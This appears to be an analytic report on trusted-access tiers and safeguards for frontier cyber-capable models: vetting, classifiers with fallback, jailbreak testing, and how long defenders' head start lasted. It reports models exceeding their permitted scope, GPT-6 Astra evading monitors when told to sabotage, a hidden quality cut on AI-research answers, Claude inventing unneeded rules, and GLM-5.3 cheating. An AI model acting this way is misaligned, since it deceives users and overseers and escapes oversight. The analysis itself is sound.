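| Programme or tier | Who qualifies | Who decides | What it enables | What is logged | How many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that build or maintain critical software | Anthropic, by invitation | Mythos Preview for security work | Classifiers monitor for misuse | More than 50 organisations |
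| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on some general models | OpenAI monitors use; storage depends on the customer's terms | Thousands across Daybreak |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on newer models; GPT-5.6-Cyber | As for Blue | Included in the Daybreak total |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI | The newest specialised model | Extra monitoring for hacking | Selected customers at first |
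| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Anthropic | Defensive work, including on Mythos models | Anthropic keeps data unless it grants an exemption | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that do offensive testing | Anthropic | Exploit development and penetration tests | As for Defense Access | Up to 75 per organisation |
| Specialized Access | Teams authorised to attack critical systems | Anthropic, with the US government | The highest-risk tests | As for Defense Access | Up to 25 per organisation |

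Anthropic strictly enforces its limits on the number of users. In its developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data.

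Anthropic and OpenAI now have similar programmes. Both let individuals into a lower tier, admit only organisations to the higher ones, and review a small group at the top more closely. Anthropic publishes more about the evidence it wants, and OpenAI more about which models each tier covers.

### What vetting can establish

Under differential access, an idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defenders get better AI than attackers, so a developer has to tell the two apart. As evidence for Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, an established security firm can provide a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it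 can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Such evidence shows that a firm exists and has probably done honest work before, but not what an employee will do next month. In penetration testing, permission from the system's owner separates a legitimate test from a crime, and that permission usually doesn't appear in the request. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added a check that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. Both companies still depend heavily on what the customer tells them.

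An invented example shows how far an imperfect check can help. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them plan to misuse it. The developer rejects 80% of the dishonest applicants, but also 10% of the honest ones:

- dishonest applicants admitted: 50 × 0.2 = 10
- honest applicants rejected: 9,950 × 0.1 = 995

Vetting is worthwhile because it reduces the number of attackers in the programme by four-fifths. But the developer turns away about 25 honest people for every dishonest one it stops, and ten attackers still get in. A stricter check would admit fewer attackers but reject more defenders. Monitoring can improve on this because it uses evidence of what people do with the model, which an application form cannot provide.

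The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is stronger for abilities that open-weight models already have, since refusing defenders those abilities protects nobody, than for abilities that only the best closed models have. Skilled researchers who work alone probably lose the most, because they can't apply for either company's higher tiers however good their record is.

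Two of the five aims in OpenAI's cybersecurity plan, "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control in deployment", are in tension. Every extra check helps the company control access but makes it harder for some defenders to get in.

### When an approved account is compromised

An attacker doesn't have to pass the vetting if they can break into an organisation that already has. Suppose each admitted organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N organisations does so is:

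1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, a programme with 50 organisations has about a 39% chance of at least one compromise that year, and a programme with 1,000 is almost certain to have one. If better security reduces each organisation's yearly chance to 0.1%, the figures fall to about 5% and 63%. So a programme that grows from dozens of members to thousands should plan for a compromise, even if all its members are honest and careful.

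This explains why both companies now spend so much effort on how people log in. Much of the risk comes from API keys, which are strings of characters that let software use a model. Anyone who copies a key can use it from their own computer until it expires. Anthropic requires organisations in the Cyber Verification Program to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief has a week at most. From 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys even in Defense Access. Under OpenAI's network rule for GPT-6 Cyber, a stolen key won't normally work from the thief's own network.

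For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Applicants attest to these controls, which is weaker than an inspection, though Anthropic's console enforces some of the rules, for example by turning off API keys for the two higher tiers.

A stolen account is much less dangerous than stolen weights because the developer can cut it off. But the developer has to notice the theft first, which usually requires records of what each account has done.

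Anthropic used to require such records without exception. Its *Cyber Use Case* application form from April excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July, these organisations could join by setting up a separate workspace with storage turned on. The current rules still require data retention by default, but an organisation with an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can join without storage for its internal work. The programme also requires human review of automated safety warnings by default. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such reviews, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there.

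Security firms have good reason to want exemptions, because their requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a collection of such requests from many firms would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data on cloud infrastructure they control. This should make the data harder to steal in one attack, provided Anthropic can still examine it quickly when something looks wrong.

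Vetting users also doesn't prevent the model from exceeding its instructions. An honest tester may ask it to examine one system and find that it has attacked another. International Business Times Australia reports that GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of OpenAI's graded runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The improvement is large if it holds outside OpenAI's tests, but the lower rate still means 7 incidents in every 10,000 runs, so thousands of users could produce them regularly. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet, and to review the model's actions before it carries them out.

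### Defenders who never apply

Most hospitals and water companies don't have a team that could use GPT-6 Cyber or Mythos safely. OpenAI plans to help some of them pay for access through a $1 billion programme for government agencies and providers of essential services. They would still lack the specialists to use the models, so the developers of both models also let security firms use them on behalf of others.

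*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, in which partners build OpenAI's models into security products and services that organisations already buy. Anthropic approves each such service separately. In a managed service, the security firm's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never writes a request to the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products if customers can't direct the model, but it does not yet approve products that let customers write their own requests.

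Access through a security firm is probably the most practical form of trusted access for a small hospital. The hospital doesn't need security keys for a model it doesn't use directly, and the developer has to vet only the firm, not each of its clients. But this makes the firm a more attractive target. Anyone who breaks into it could learn about unrepaired flaws at every hospital it serves, and might also be able to use the model.

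## Can the public have the same model with its dangerous abilities blocked?

A developer can vet some users and filter what the model does for everyone else. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, so it can still write exploits. Anthropic runs it with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, and a weaker model answers the requests they flag. This blocks most of the dangerous hacking help, but many people who have done nothing wrong also get the weaker model's answers.

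### What happens to a request

A detector called a probe screens all Fable 5 traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works. The probe passes anything suspicious, such as a request for an exploit, to a second classifier, a language model trained for the purpose. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, on variations that imitate jailbreaks, and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

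In Anthropic's apps at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests in place of Fable 5, and the app told the user which model had replied. This is called fallback. Blocked requests through the API fail and return a reason unless the customer has turned on fallback. A company that builds software on Fable 5 therefore has to plan for requests that get no answer.

Fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since a wrongly diverted user still gets an answer from a strong model. This helps explain why Anthropic could launch with such a broad filter. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

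The classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because a copy could have much of Fable 5's ability and none of its safeguards. The company also has a commercial reason to prevent copies.

For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
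|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploit development | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls this the safety margin and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

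The classifiers work well when nobody is trying to evade them. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagging took an average of 27 turns, so the model can work on a forbidden task for a while first. But when Anthropic blocked flagged requests without a fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests.

The design also includes the 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out that at launch the rule overrode existing contracts in which Anthropic had promised to store nothing, and customers could not opt out.

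### Astra's safeguards

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own set of hacking requests that use jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% wouldn't be enough by itself, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be:

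1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra has other safeguards, including classifiers that read its activations. Still, the calculation shows why a developer needs to detect people who keep trying. OpenAI investigates misuse after the fact. For accounts it considers risky, Astra also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and the monitoring systems consider more context.

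OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the user never authorised. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task running through the API ends. This mainly protects against the model's own misbehaviour, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

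The two companies' designs overlap a good deal. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse and reviews traffic afterwards. Both companies warned customers to expect interruptions to legitimate work, and OpenAI said the interruptions could affect tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. It aims to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

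At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing through a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. This is indirect evidence about Fable 5, because the system card's estimate of about 1,000 hours is for a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one fairly simple task. A private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

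The contestants also worked under restrictions that an attacker might not face. They had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

AISI made more progress in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. With about two more days of work, they sometimes got it to take several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. These were interim results, and AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

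Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. Copying a public jailbreak therefore seems unlikely to work, but a skilled team that develops its own can make progress quickly. This is roughly what Anthropic's aim implies, though "a few hours" is uncomfortably short even for answers to single questions.

In Anthropic's automated tests, an attacking model had up to 400 turns to get its target to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and try again after a block. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% and 73% with two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.7 could usually do, so the low rate for Fable 5 reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

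These tests didn't settle the matter. In June, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples didn't come from Fable 5, that the others contained only public information, and that it had found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards. A jailbreak also led to the US export controls that interrupted access to the model that month. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. That result is only weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new technique.

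Anthropic then proposed a scale for comparing jailbreaks, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

In September, Anthropic reported that it knew of no jailbreak for Fable 5.1 rated Critical, the top level. This is a weaker claim than having found no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak known only to one trusted laboratory would score zero for how easily attackers could find it, and so could be rated below Critical.

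The outside tests of Fable 5.1 were nevertheless encouraging:

- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model, which supplied the decisive steps.
- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and got useful information on two, both of them dual-use.

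Most of the published tests measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's aim also depends on detecting successful jailbreaks, and there is much less public evidence about how quickly the company would notice one that the person who found it kept secret. A jailbreak that takes a week to develop is tolerable if Anthropic blocks it the next day, but much less so if it works for three months.

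### Why most diverted sessions are harmless

At launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose the figure is exactly 5%, that 100 out of a million sessions are malicious, and that the classifiers catch 95 of those 100. The 100 and the 95 are invented numbers.

- sessions diverted: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- malicious sessions among them: 95
- share of diversions that stopped an attacker: 95 ÷ 50,000 = 0.19%

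In this example, the classifiers catch 95% of attackers, but attackers are so rare that more than 99.8% of the people diverted are honest. Even if there were 20 times as many malicious sessions and the classifiers caught the same proportion, only 3.8% of diversions would stop an attacker.

The filter can still be worthwhile, depending on the harm it prevents. It diverts about 525 honest sessions for each malicious one, so if a diversion costs an honest user $5 of time on average, stopping one malicious session costs about $2,600. That is worth paying to stop an attacker from shutting down a hospital, but not to withhold an exploit that anyone can download.

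The filter works as Anthropic intended when it diverts an honest penetration tester's request for an exploit to Opus 4.8. Better classifiers can reduce mistaken diversions, such as when a student asks how a vaccine works, but they can't do much for the penetration tester, whose request may be identical to an attacker's.

### Why verified users can have a looser filter

Anthropic planned to block high-risk dual-use work in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

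Let p be the chance that a request comes from an attacker, H the harm of helping an attacker, and B the benefit of helping an honest user. A developer should allow the request if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

p × H < (1 − p) × B

If helping an attacker does 50 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, the developer should allow a request only when p, the probability that it comes from an attacker, is below 1/51, or about 2%.

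Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 members of the public ask for exploits and 50 of them are attackers. Since p is 5%, the developer should block them all, even though 950 have honest reasons. But if it first vets them, and rejects 80% of the attackers and 10% of the honest users, 10 attackers and 855 honest users remain. That lowers p to about 1.2%, so the developer should allow the same request to the same model.

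Verification isn't enough for some requests. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit, p would have to be below about 0.1%, which this vetting process doesn't achieve. Developers therefore have good reason to ban some activities even for their most trusted users. The same logic supports OpenAI's stricter treatment of risky accounts, since a higher p justifies a tighter filter.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

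Security workers lost access to Fable 5 for much of their ordinary work, including penetration tests and writing exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Forrester predicted that the first document most security teams shared about the model would list prompts that avoid the fallback. If that is right, an overly broad filter gives honest experts a reason to learn how to get around it. Forrester also objected that Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable risk for security teams around the world, with no real public say.

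Biologists faced heavier restrictions at launch because Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Software developers got Fable 5 sooner, but the broad block mainly hurt people with questions about biology. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad.

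The safeguards also intervened in work that has little to do with hacking or biology. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where a safeguard intervened.

Companies that had negotiated zero data retention had to choose between that protection and the best model. The rule mattered most to firms whose prompts contain other people's confidential information, such as law firms and banks. Anthropic said it would log all human access to the stored data and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. But a company may have promised its clients that nobody would store their information at all.

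Anthropic partly reversed this rule in September. In the long term, it plans to replace the rule with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-controlled storage system, in which customers also do any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic apparently thinks it can manage for a while without a record of these customers' traffic. This exemption is easier to defend for known companies than for anonymous accounts, but it also suggests that the original rule was broader than necessary.

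#### The hidden limit on AI research

The worst mistake affected AI researchers. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing chips or training systems. Anthropic was worried about speeding up rivals who might not have adequate safeguards. Unlike the other safeguards, this one was invisible to users. The model kept answering, but Anthropic made the answers less effective. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

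Few people would have encountered the limit, but any researcher who got a poor answer now had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Such doubt is especially harmful in research, where a subtly wrong answer can ruin an experiment. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison also quotes, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's. He argued that the policy would therefore increase Anthropic's advantage without stopping the frontier from advancing.

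Anthropic apologised within two days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and quicker to release. This is a real advantage, but it depends on deceiving customers about what they are paying for. Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, and flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model, as flagged requests about hacking and biology do.

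The damage to trust lasted much longer. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reported that machine-learning users complained in late November that Claude was obstructing their long projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed some of the trouble on excessive caution. In a long task, he said, the model may make up extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. That may well be the whole explanation, but users would have found it easier to believe if Anthropic had never hidden a restriction.

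### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

Anthropic revised its biology classifier first. In August, it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now, for example, help people interpret laboratory results and help doctors with more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

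Anthropic narrowed its hacking safeguards next, with Fable 5.1 in September. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards than with Fable 5. Some of the reduction came from better classifiers and some from a policy change that lets the model search source code for flaws. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software. The model is still not allowed to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for flaws. Most commercial software reaches users in compiled form, so the compiled program is often all an attacker has.

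The policy change probably added little risk. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and the generally available Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. An attacker blocked from using Fable 5.1 for this work could have used Opus 5 instead, with almost the same results. The gap is much larger for working exploits, which Mythos 5.1 produced in 98% of trials in the Firefox test and Opus 5 in 52%.

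In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, much of the original inconvenience came from imprecise classifiers and wasn't necessary for safety.

Fallback only works if the replacement model is less dangerous than the one it replaces, and better classifiers won't change that. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it sent diverted biology requests to Opus 5 but still sent most hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. A likely reason is that Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in only 9% of the Firefox trials. As Anthropic's ordinary models improve, it will have to keep an old model in service for these requests, put stronger filters on the newer ones, or accept that the abilities it once blocked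 have become widely available.

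## Does restricting access give defenders enough time?

Anthropic says defenders' head start lasted a little over five months. Large software companies used that time to find and fix many flaws. By the time an open-weight model could do similar work, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws Claude models had found in their code.

### How long the head start lasted

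Other American developers caught up first. By early May, less than a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about equal to it. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. When AISI later tested the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners were using, it was ahead again.

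Anyone could use GPT-5.5, but some uses were restricted. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that the public version refused to write an exploit for a known flaw, while a tier for vetted defenders wrote one. Anthropic made a similar arrangement when it launched Fable 5 in June. So within about two months, the public could buy a model of roughly this ability, with filters restricting its use for hacking. Attackers who couldn't get past the filters had to wait for an open-weight model.

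In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that wait usually is. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

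Four to seven months after 7 April falls between early August and early November. AISI cautioned that its figure was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and at first they didn't. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in July but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

The next candidate was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. CAISI had published an assessment of the model on 17 September, so it was available by then, just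 over five months after Anthropic's announcement.

It is less certain that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that it scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back from mid-September gives February or March, just before Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but violated instructions in others, which is a reason to treat its scores with care.

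A test on a real flaw also suggests that open models still lagged behind closed ones. In October, the developers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, fixed a flaw that attackers can exploit only by adapting their program to each target. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports that the best closed models adapted the program in hours, while the open models Hacktron tried did not succeed.

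The evidence best supports a head start of five to six months over attackers who want a model that can build a complete exploit unaided. The head start was longer for the hardest exploits and may not have ended. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, but the warning also meant admitting that its partners' advantage had shrunk.

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which means December 2026 at the earliest. By Anthropic's assessment, an open-weight model with comparable abilities existed less than four months later. The forecast could still prove right, since one model isn't "many", but defenders who planned around December had less time than they thought.

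### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that most of these organisations had each found hundreds, and that several were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

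Mozilla has the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. It made the repairs before releasing the browser, so attackers couldn't use those flaws against that version. But Anthropic didn't say in its update how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had repaired. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

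Anthropic answered part of this by publishing a running count for a separate effort, in which it searches open-source software itself. Outside security firms check some of the results before Anthropic reports them to the people who maintain the code. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
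| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for that.

The 1.7% alone is an unfair measure of the effort, since most candidates have never reached anyone who could fix them. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the findings they received. Many of those reports are recent, and the usual practice is to give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public. But the recent reports don't explain the whole shortfall. In September the security company VulnCheck counted about 2,300 findings that had reached maintainers. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, only about 27% of them had a known fix by November.

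VulnCheck's count of repairs is lower still. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger in November, only 15 more than in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's count rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic says maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so the true number could be higher than either count.

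Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94% covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in the November ledger. Daniel Stenberg of curl had received 45 reports by then. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed flaws of low severity.

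Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, where the ledger had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, which is still a large share. Maintainers with limited time need to know which report to open first, and a list that marks nearly everything as urgent doesn't help much with that.

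Companies that pay people to repair their code have moved much faster. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and more than 5,100 over the year. Oracle moved its main security updates from quarterly to monthly. Many AI tools contributed to the increase in fixes, so Glasswing accounts for at most part of it.

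In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, subject to its security requirements. They included providers of power, water and health care, which had been mostly missing from the first group. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. This was the right change, because by then there was too little capacity for repairs.

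### Why finding more flaws can mean fixing fewer

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's list of open-source candidates grew by 14,947, from 23,019 to 37,966. The later figure includes candidates found by other Claude models. Maintainers had patched at least 75 flaws by the first date and 629 by the second, so they patched at most 554 in between. If only one in ten of the new candidates is real, previously unknown and worth repairing, that is still about 1,500 flaws, or almost three for every patch.

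Finding a flaw that already exists in the code doesn't change how safe the software is until somebody repairs it, and other people can find the same flaw in the meantime. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen an AI tool identify a flaw that a different researcher later found independently. Attackers with similar tools can presumably do the same. Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so in those cases the duplicate discovery was harmless.

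A flood of reports can even slow repairs, because someone has to check each one. In a hypothetical project, volunteers have 100 hours a month for security. Checking a report takes one hour and repairing a flaw takes ten. Every report describes a real flaw, and the volunteers check all the reports before repairing anything.

| Reports a month | Hours left for repairs | Flaws fixed a month | Flaws waiting after six months |
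|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 270 |
| 80 | 20 | 2 | 468 |

With five times as many reports, the volunteers fix about half as many flaws. They could stop reading once they had enough to do, but then they might miss the worst flaw. False alarms make the problem worse because they take time to check and lead to no repairs. This is probably why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

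AI can also reduce the work of fixing each flaw. If each report came with a draft repair good enough to cut the job from ten hours to two, the volunteers who get 50 reports a month could fix 25 flaws instead of five. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic includes a draft repair when its tools have produced one, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write their own. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request. This removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but volunteers who were already short of time have to check the results themselves.

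### Patches as a guide for attackers

Once a patch is published, defenders need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, then write an exploit and look for computers that still run the old version. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw, but anyone can read a patch to open-source software as soon as it is released.

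Models are good at using a patch to write an exploit. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a very similar task in which the model receives the patch along with the flawed code.

Suppose that each week people patch a fifth of the computers that are still vulnerable. After four weeks, 0.8⁴, or about 41%, are still exposed. An attacker who needs four weeks to write the exploit can use it against that 41%, while one who needs a day can use it against about 97%. The faster attacker has more than twice as many targets, even though people install the patch at the same rate.

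Two cases from the autumn show how much the time defenders have to update can vary. The company behind Plex, a program for streaming films from a home server, fixed four flaws in early August. By 20 October, about ten weeks later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed them as exploited, and Plex confirmed that attackers were installing malicious software through them. Defenders had far less time to fix a login flaw in OpenSSH that mainly affected Alpine Linux. Hackaday reports that attackers were using it within about a week of disclosure, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

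Organisations delay installing patches so they can test them first, because a bad update can stop a business as effectively as an attack. In April, a Windows security update could make some of the servers that manage company logins restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Testing 100 Microsoft fixes a month was manageable, but testing 1,100 is much harder. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, had warned in an April memo that "current patch cycles, response processes, and risk metrics were not built for this environment", as quoted in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

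A head start therefore has to give vendors time to fix flaws and their customers time to install the fixes. If a vendor fixed a flaw in month four but a hospital didn't install the fix until month eight, the hospital was still vulnerable to that flaw when GLM-5.3 appeared.

### Attacks since April

The feared wave of attacks hasn't shown up in the available counts. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of newly catalogued flaws was far higher in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year. By mid-November, the public catalogue had gained about 95,000 flaws in 2026, and CISA had listed around 200 of them, or about 0.2%, as known to be exploited.

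This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, including the idea that attackers soon exploit every new flaw. But the figures for the first half of the year end in June, before open-weight models had caught up, so they cover only the head start. The counts are also of flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw on CISA's list may have let attackers into one computer or ten thousand.

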